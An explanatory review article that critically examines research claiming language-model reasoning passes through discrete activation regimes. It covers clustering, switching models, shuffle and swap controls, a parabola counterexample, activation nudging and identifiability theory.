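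The paper also uses energy and cluster statistics, together with token count, to predict which answers are wrong. For Llama on GSM8K, the combined features had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.532, compared with 0.514 for token count alone. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, they scored 0.491, below token count's 0.580. For another model, Phi-4-mini, on GSM8K, they scored much higher than token count on a different measure of accuracy (0.644 against 0.395). The paper does not test the cluster statistics separately, so the improvement could come entirely from the energy measure.

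### Shuffling the steps

The decisive control is to shuffle the steps before adding them up:

1. Keep the Gram matrix of every step, but put the steps of each answer in random order.
2. Recompute the running total and its eigenvalues.
3. Cluster the shuffled data from scratch, and separately label them with the original cluster centres.
4. Count the transitions, repeat with many random orders, and compare the matrices with the original.

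If the shuffled answers give nearly the same matrix, the order of the reasoning is not needed to explain the matrix. Shuffling the finished labels would be the wrong control because it would destroy the upward trend.

Two effects complicate the comparison between original and shuffled answers. Shuffling does not change the running total at the end of an answer, so whichever step comes last has the same coordinates. If the original centres are used, at least one of the four labels in a four-step answer therefore stays the same. The matrices can also differ because steps vary in length. Steps of 60, 20, 20 and 20 tokens give totals of 60, 80, 100 and 120, while the reverse order gives 20, 40, 60 and 120. To test whether content matters, a researcher could also replace the token vectors with random ones and keep the length of every step.

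Clustering each step's own matrix instead of a running total would remove the guaranteed growth, but the activations could still reveal the step's position. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that activations recorded just before each step lie in different regions depending on the step's number, and that a linear classifier can separate them. This result is better evidence that models represent their progress through an answer, because it doesn't use a running total. But that representation could be a continuous count, like the count of characters in a line.

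*CTRLS* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that computes a separate Gram matrix for each step and uses its eigenvectors as well as its eigenvalues. The method groups the steps into 64 states and uses these states to guide the model's writing. With 20 attempts per question and a sampling temperature of 0.5, guidance raised the share of GSM8K questions that Llama solved at least once from 72.5 to as much as 82.5 per cent. On MATH, the share was 50 per cent without guidance and between 47.5 and 60 per cent with it, depending on the amount of random exploration. A conference reviewer recommended accepting the paper but wrote that the clustering lacked theoretical or empirical support as a measure of what reasoning steps mean. Repeating the experiment with arbitrary states, or with step numbers as states, would show whether the benefit depends on these clusters.

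Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use spectral analysis of activations to decide when a model should stop reasoning. Their method, STARS, reduced the resources needed for generation by more than 45 per cent under fixed token budgets and improved accuracy over standard step-by-step reasoning. These results give a practical reason to measure progress, but they are not evidence of discrete phases, because a stopping rule can work with a continuous measure.

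### Labels taken from the text

Other researchers label the steps by what they say, so the labels do not depend on accumulated activations. The transition matrix for the four categories in *PRISM* combines four reasoning models and four benchmarks:

| | Next: setup | Next: computation | Next: verification | Next: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Now: setup** | 0.419 | 0.445 | 0.098 | 0.038 |
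| **Now: computation** | 0.079 | 0.715 | 0.147 | 0.060 |
| **Now: verification** | 0.119 | 0.320 | 0.438 | 0.124 |
| **Now: final answer** | 0.076 | 0.131 | 0.326 | 0.466 |

Setup comes first in 98 per cent of answers, but a model can leave any state it enters. Verification follows a step labelled as a final answer about a third of the time. Computation follows verification almost as often, and this return is 5.9 percentage points more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Strictly one-way clusters could not show such returns, because the total keeps growing even when a model goes back to check its work.

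The two matrices are not directly comparable because the *PRISM* models often write far longer answers, some with more than 100 steps. Labeling text also involves choices, such as where to divide the steps. *PRISM* splits them at blank lines, so a model that spreads one calculation over more paragraphs will seem to stay in computation longer, much as faster sampling lengthened the runs of a smooth signal. *PRISM* also found that a second-order chain had the best BIC. This could reflect how the models reason, or it could be because each category covers several kinds of step.

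Some studies take their categories from research on people. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a theory that Alan Schoenfeld based on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud while solving mathematics problems. The theory has six kinds of episode: reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to eight categories and automatically labels every sentence. A sentence's category depends on its function, so a planning sentence late in an answer can receive the same label as one at the start.

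## Switching models of language-model activations

K-means gives two reasoning steps the same label when their activations are similar. In a switching model, the label also selects the rule for how activations change from one step to the next, so these labeled regimes could be better evidence that a language model has discrete modes of reasoning. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* makes the strongest recent case for such modes. In it, Abir Harrasse, Michael Lan and colleagues compare ordinary language models with versions fine-tuned for reasoning. Their work builds on two earlier models.

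### Earlier regimes

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the last layer's activation vector after each sentence for eight models, giving about 40,000 transitions. A single linear rule predicted the next vector with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.51. The distribution of prediction errors had several peaks, so they divided the errors into four regimes with a Gaussian mixture and interpreted these as phases such as answer synthesis and failure loops. A switching model with four regimes reached an R² of 0.68 on held-out answers.

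Several peaks in the errors are weak evidence of regimes, because a straight line fitted to a curve also leaves errors with an irregular distribution. The preprocessing may also have contributed to the peaks, because Carson and Reisizadeh first removed every transition in which the vector moved less than a set distance. In one dimension, removing the small values from a bell curve leaves two humps, but the effect is weaker in many dimensions, where small moves are rare. Part of the improvement came from compressing the vectors to 40 dimensions. In a separate comparison, one regime in 40 dimensions scored 0.58 and four regimes scored 0.74.

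Their second experiment compared a switching model with a continuous alternative, a recurrent network. They inserted misinformation into the reasoning of two language models and measured, sentence by sentence, how likely each was to call the claim true. For Llama-2-70B, a switching model with three regimes predicted the next vector with an R² of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for the recurrent network and 0.35 for a linear rule. Outperforming both is better evidence for switching than outperforming the linear rule alone, though it depends on how well they trained the network.

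They also point out that the models' belief scores clustered near 0 and 1. The score is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between the log-probabilities of "true" and "false". If d were spread evenly from −10 to 10, 86 per cent of the scores would still fall below 0.2 or above 0.8, the limits Carson and Reisizadeh used for their two stable regimes.

*PRISM* looks for regimes within a single step rather than phases that last several steps. It takes the activations at the step's first token in every layer and clusters them with a separate Gaussian mixture for each of its four text categories. It also uses a matrix to link the cluster in a step's last layer to what follows. For one model on science questions, setup steps that ended in one cluster led to another setup step 80 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for another cluster. The activations thus contain information about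 the next step that the category label lacks, but a continuous position in activation space could provide it just as well as discrete clusters.

### One vector per sentence

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues process each written answer as follows:

1. Take one activation vector per sentence, from a single layer.
2. Compress the vectors with CEBRA, an encoder developed for neural recordings. Call the compressed vector z.
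3. Fit a switching model, in which a first-order Markov chain selects the regime s, and each regime has its own linear rule: z(t+1) = Aₛ·z(t) + bₛ + noise.
4. Repeat the fit with different numbers of regimes and keep the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion.
5. Label each sentence with its most probable regime, given the whole answer.

CEBRA is a contrastive encoder, which means that it learns from pairs. For each sentence, training picks a neighbouring sentence from the same answer as a positive partner. The negative partners are distant sentences or sentences from other problems. The encoder minimizes

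loss = −log [exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ))]

Here s₊ is the similarity to the positive partner, each s₋ is the similarity to a negative partner, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as neighbouring sentences move together and other sentences move apart. Training therefore pushes the encoder towards a z that changes slowly, and labels based on a slowly changing quantity persist.

The team studied four pairs of models. In three, the reasoning model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The fourth pair was Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. The questions came from three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP) and from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

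### Base and reasoning models

The table gives averages over the four datasets, with the base model before each arrow and the reasoning model after it. Persistence is the share of sentences that keep the previous label. The effective number of regimes equals the actual number if the model uses them all equally often. Transition distance measures how far each row of the transition matrix is from a row of equal probabilities. A smaller spectral gap means slower mixing between regimes. The last column is not from the paper:

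| Pair | Effective regimes | Persistence | Spectral gap | Transition distance | Persistence − 1/regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.24 → 0.07 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen/QwQ 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.14 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

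Transition distance gives almost no information about which regime follows which, although the paper treats the rise in this measure as its most consistent evidence that fine-tuning creates more differentiated transitions. If a regime's chance of repeating is the only entry in its row above 1/K, where K is the number of regimes, the distance equals that chance minus 1/K, however the other entries are arranged. The last column matches all eight distances to within 0.02. The autoregressive signal from the earlier example has no states, but it scores 0.41 when cut into thirds.

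A measure of agreement between datasets has a similar weakness. The team trained the encoder on GSM8K, fitted four regimes to each dataset and compared the transition matrices on a scale where identical matrices score 1. Among three of the datasets, each pair scored at least 0.85. Yet two matrices with 0.8 on the diagonal would score 0.80 even if they had no switches between regimes in common.

The larger number of regimes in reasoning models may be partly due to the amount of text. In the ramp example, the Bayesian information criterion selected more states for the same continuous signal when there were more measurements. Reasoning models tend to write longer answers, and none of the paper's controls matches the number of sentences.

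The team suggests that reinforcement learning produces persistence because it rewards whole answers, which favours coherent strategies, while next-token prediction does not. However, the three imitating models learned by next-token prediction, so any such effect must have come from the text they imitated. When the team itself trained Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the effective number of regimes rose from 2 to 9 on MATH-500 within the first quarter of training, but persistence fell.

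### What the controls exclude

The team tested whether CEBRA creates the persistence by retraining it with positive partners drawn at random from non-adjacent sentences of the same answer. The reasoning model remained more persistent than its base model in all 12 combinations of three model pairs and four datasets, although the gap was only 0.01 for Qwen-14B on MATH-500. The difference between models therefore doesn't come from pairing neighbours, but the encoder may still create some of the persistence, because training still pulls sentences from the same answer together. Replacing CEBRA with principal component analysis, a linear method that ignores order, gave much lower persistence.

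A prior adds imaginary transitions to the observed counts before the program estimates the matrix. The formula for the persistence prior adds the same number to every entry, which pulls each row towards equal probabilities, although the paper describes the prior as encouraging regimes to repeat. Removing it changed the transition distance by less than 0.01, so it was not the cause of the persistence. But a prior with this formula could hardly have caused persistence, so the test rules out less than the prior's name suggests.

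In a more informative control, the team kept only the GSM8K problems that both models in a pair had solved, and fixed the number of regimes at five. Persistence was still higher in the reasoning models, at 0.69 versus 0.56 for the Qwen-1.5B pair and 0.90 versus 0.71 for the Qwen-14B pair. So neither correct answers nor a larger number of regimes explains the difference. Writing style still could explain it, because a model that spreads one thought over more sentences will seem to stay in a regime longer.

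Shuffling the sentences within each answer tests whether their order matters. For the reasoning version of Qwen-14B on GSM8K, shuffling shortened the average run of one label from 7.98 sentences to 3.04. The switching model's R² was 0.061 higher than that of a single linear rule before shuffling, and 0.349 lower afterward. Clusters alone therefore cannot explain the results, but any smoothly changing signal would also lose its persistence when shuffled.

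With five equally common labels in random order, a run would average 1.25 sentences. After shuffling, runs in the base version of Llama still averaged 4.55 sentences on GSM8K, which is possible only if two randomly chosen sentences from the same answer share a label at least 78 per cent of the time. This suggests that some regimes mainly reflect differences between answers, as the states in brain scans sometimes reflected differences between people.

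The team also used the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, which compares the squared one-step matrix with the transitions counted over two steps. For most reasoning models, the mismatch was smaller than for labels in random order. But if the one-step matrix is estimated from the shuffled labels themselves, their mismatch should be zero apart from sampling error. If the researcher keeps the original one-step matrix, the shuffled labels have a large mismatch, and almost any persistent sequence has a smaller one. For example, the autoregressive signal cut at its median would have a mismatch of 0.08, compared with 0.51 for its shuffled labels, even though its labels are not a first-order chain. The paper does not make clear which version of the test the team used.

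In a second test, a first-order chain did better than a second-order one in most runs of the reasoning models. The labels come from a model that assumes a first-order chain, which makes this result more likely.

### A parabola with two regimes

A single smooth curve can pass the two remaining controls, the gain over a linear rule and the loss from swapping regime labels, so passing them doesn't show that each regime has its own dynamics. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the next value to predict is x², so that one rule applies everywhere and nothing switches.

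The best single line is flat at 1/3, because the left and right halves of the curve cancel. Its R² is 0. With two lines, the best fit is

−x − 1/6 for negative x, and x − 1/6 for positive x

The average squared error falls from 4/45 to 1/180, so R² rises to 0.94. Fitting one line to each of K equal stretches of the range gives an R² of 1 − 1/K⁴, which is 0, 0.94, 0.988 and 0.996 for one to four lines. The paper reports the same kind of curve for language models, where the first few regimes improve the fit and later ones add little, and presents it as support for a small set of discrete states.

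Swapping the two lines, so that each half of the curve gets the rule for the other half, raises the average squared error to 241/180, about 15 times the variance of x², and lowers R² to about −14. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean.

In the paper's version, the team randomly reassigned the fitted rules to the regimes 50 times and averaged the results. R² fell substantially for every model and dataset, and more so in later layers. The team concluded that the regimes are distinct dynamical modes. But least squares gives each regime the linear rule with the smallest error there, so reassigning the rules cannot improve the fit to the same data. The size of the drop shows how much the local rules differ, and such rules differ along any strongly curved function.

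A small change gives the parabola persistent labels as well. Let x follow the autoregressive rule with a = 0.9, and let y be the square of the previous x. The best linear rule predicts the next y with an R² of 0.66, because successive values of y are correlated. Two linear rules, one for each sign of x, reach at least 0.88. The sign of x stays the same at 86 per cent of steps, and shuffling the steps reduces this to 50 per cent. The system has no regimes, even though its labels persist and depend on order, two linear rules predict better than one, and swapping the rules makes the predictions worse.

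The gains in the language models were much smaller. On GSM8K and MATH-500, switching raised R² by 0.035 to 0.116. The gain was larger in the base model than in the reasoning model in all six comparisons. This is not what we would expect if fine-tuning made the activations depend more strongly on regimes.

The scores may also overstate how well the switching model predicts, because a label inferred from the whole answer can depend on the vector the model has to predict. Gaussian noise is unpredictable, but choosing between predictions of −0.8 and 0.8 after seeing each value would give an R² of 0.64. The negative scores after shuffling suggest that this hindsight does not fully explain the model's performance, since it would help with shuffled sentences too.

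### The missing control

None of the controls in the main text or the appendices keeps the autocorrelation of the activations while removing the regimes. The single linear autoregression comes closest, but the team used it only as a baseline for prediction and did not generate artificial answers from it and look for regimes in them.

Linear surrogate data would not be enough here, since the parabola also differs from a linear process. A better control would use a smooth nonlinear rule:

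1. Train a small neural network with smooth units to predict each sentence's activation vector from the previous one.
2. Generate artificial answers from the network's predictions plus noise, with the same numbers of sentences as the real answers.
3. Retrain CEBRA on the artificial answers, refit the switching model and choose the number of regimes again.
4. Compare persistence, the gain over a linear rule and the loss from swapping with the real results.

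The artificial data should start as activation vectors and then pass through the encoder, because CEBRA is nonlinear and can make a linear relationship curved, much as cubing a linear signal made it appear to have bursts. The researcher should also compare the smooth network directly with the switching model on held-out answers, as in the dispute over steps and ramps.

### Transplanted dynamics

An intervention can show that a measured quantity affects the output, which a table of transitions cannot do. The team therefore tried to impose a reasoning model's dynamics on its base model. Every 20 tokens, a program encoded the base model's activation vector, found the nearest regime of the reasoning model, looked up the regime most likely to come next, and nudged the activations towards that regime's prediction.

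The test used only problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the nudges and eight new attempts, Qwen-1.5B solved 60 per cent of its 50 GSM8K problems, and Llama solved 46 per cent of its 30. In four other settings, the share solved was between 22 and 33 per cent.

The paper compares these figures with a baseline of zero, which results from how the team chose the problems. A model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts will fail eight times in a row 43 per cent of the time. In eight new attempts without nudges, it has a 57 per cent chance of solving that problem at least once. The paper does not report new attempts without nudges, so it is uncertain whether the nudges improved the results, or by how much.

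The link to regimes is also weak. The most likely next regime is usually the current one, so most nudges would not transfer a rule about switching. The formula also makes every nudge 8 units long whenever the activation vector is at least 10 units long, however small the predicted difference. Researchers could test whether the direction matters by using nudges of the same length in random directions, and whether the regimes matter by using nudges from a smooth model.

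*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) included such baselines in a different experiment. Akarlar sampled the same prompts repeatedly from a small Qwen model and selected those that sometimes led to a correct answer and sometimes to a false one. Replacing an activation in a false run with one from a correct run corrected the answer in 33.3 per cent of trials at the best layer, compared with 10.4 per cent for new samples without replacement and 12.5 per cent for activations from a different prompt. The reverse replacement made correct answers wrong in up to 87.5 per cent of trials. Akarlar interprets the difference between the two directions as a sign that false answers occupy a stable basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

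Replacing the activation at one layer and step fixed 29.2 per cent of answers in one part of the study and 12.5 per cent in another, but each replacement figure is based on only 24 trials. The asymmetry also needs its own baseline, because if only about a tenth of ordinary samples are correct, a disturbed run will often end in a false answer even if there is no basin. The runs separate abruptly at the first generated token, but tokens are discrete, so two runs that pick different words will separate abruptly even if the activations respond smoothly to each word.

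### Useful regimes

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues also used the regimes to improve reasoning models. Their method, PrefixGuard, starts four answers, stops each after at most a quarter of the token budget, and continues the one with the best score. The score includes a penalty for sentences in regimes that had often led to wrong answers. PrefixGuard then generates more answers and selects one. They compared it with self-consistency, which samples several complete answers and takes the most common result.

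PrefixGuard was more accurate in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The largest gain, 12.5 points, was in a setting where self-consistency's accuracy had a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Individual gains are therefore uncertain, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If both methods were equally likely to win each setting, 11 or more wins would occur about 0.3 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes the settings are independent, which is not fully true because they share models and datasets.

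This comparison is good evidence that the whole scoring method is useful, but it doesn't test discreteness, because only PrefixGuard learns from earlier right and wrong answers; self-consistency does not. A fair test would compare PrefixGuard with a method that learns a continuous score from the same answers and uses it to choose between the same starts.

The regimes also partly match the content of the text. A language model labelled each sentence by its role. In the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B, a single regime contained 78 per cent of the sentences that expressed or managed uncertainty and 68 per cent of those that checked earlier work. A region of a continuous space could match these roles just as well.

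A continuous measure of activations can be useful without being divided into discrete states. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* gives each answer one continuous score, without using regimes or a transition matrix. The score averages how much the activations change between tokens, giving more weight to the layers that transform them most. In reasoning models, correct answers tended to score higher than incorrect ones, particularly on mathematics problems. For one model on MATH-500, the score still helped predict correctness among answers of similar length.

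### What identifiability guarantees

A statistical model is identifiable if two different versions of it cannot produce the same distribution of data. Without this property, two researchers could fit contradictory regimes to the same data equally well. Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, prove that a broad family of switching models is identifiable. This means the distribution of the data determines the number of regimes and the rule within each one, though not how the regimes are labeled.

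The proof assumes that a model from the family generated the data. There must be finitely many regimes, and their rules must differ over more than isolated points. Within each regime, the variables must follow an analytic function of their past, meaning one that equals a power series near every point, plus Gaussian noise. If the researcher sees the variables only through another function, that function must be piecewise linear and almost never send two different inputs to the same output. Even then, the hidden variables can be recovered only up to a linear transformation and a shift, unless further conditions hold.

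The model also assumes that a regime can depend on earlier regimes but not on continuous variables such as x. The two lines fitted to the parabola break this assumption because the sign of x determines which line applies.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* contains a similar proof for linear rules that assumes the number of regimes is known. The paper presents its theory as conditions for interpreting the regimes, not as a claim that a switching model exactly describes language-model activations. It also proves that persistence is not identifiable when the fitted number of regimes is too large. A regime can then split into copies with the same rule, and switching between the copies lowers persistence without changing the fit.

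The number of regimes also depends on which rules the researcher allows within a regime. The parabola is an analytic function, so with Gaussian noise added it is a one-regime model in the family that Balsells-Rodas and colleagues studied. A researcher who allows only linear rules will need at least two regimes, and more data will justify more regimes.
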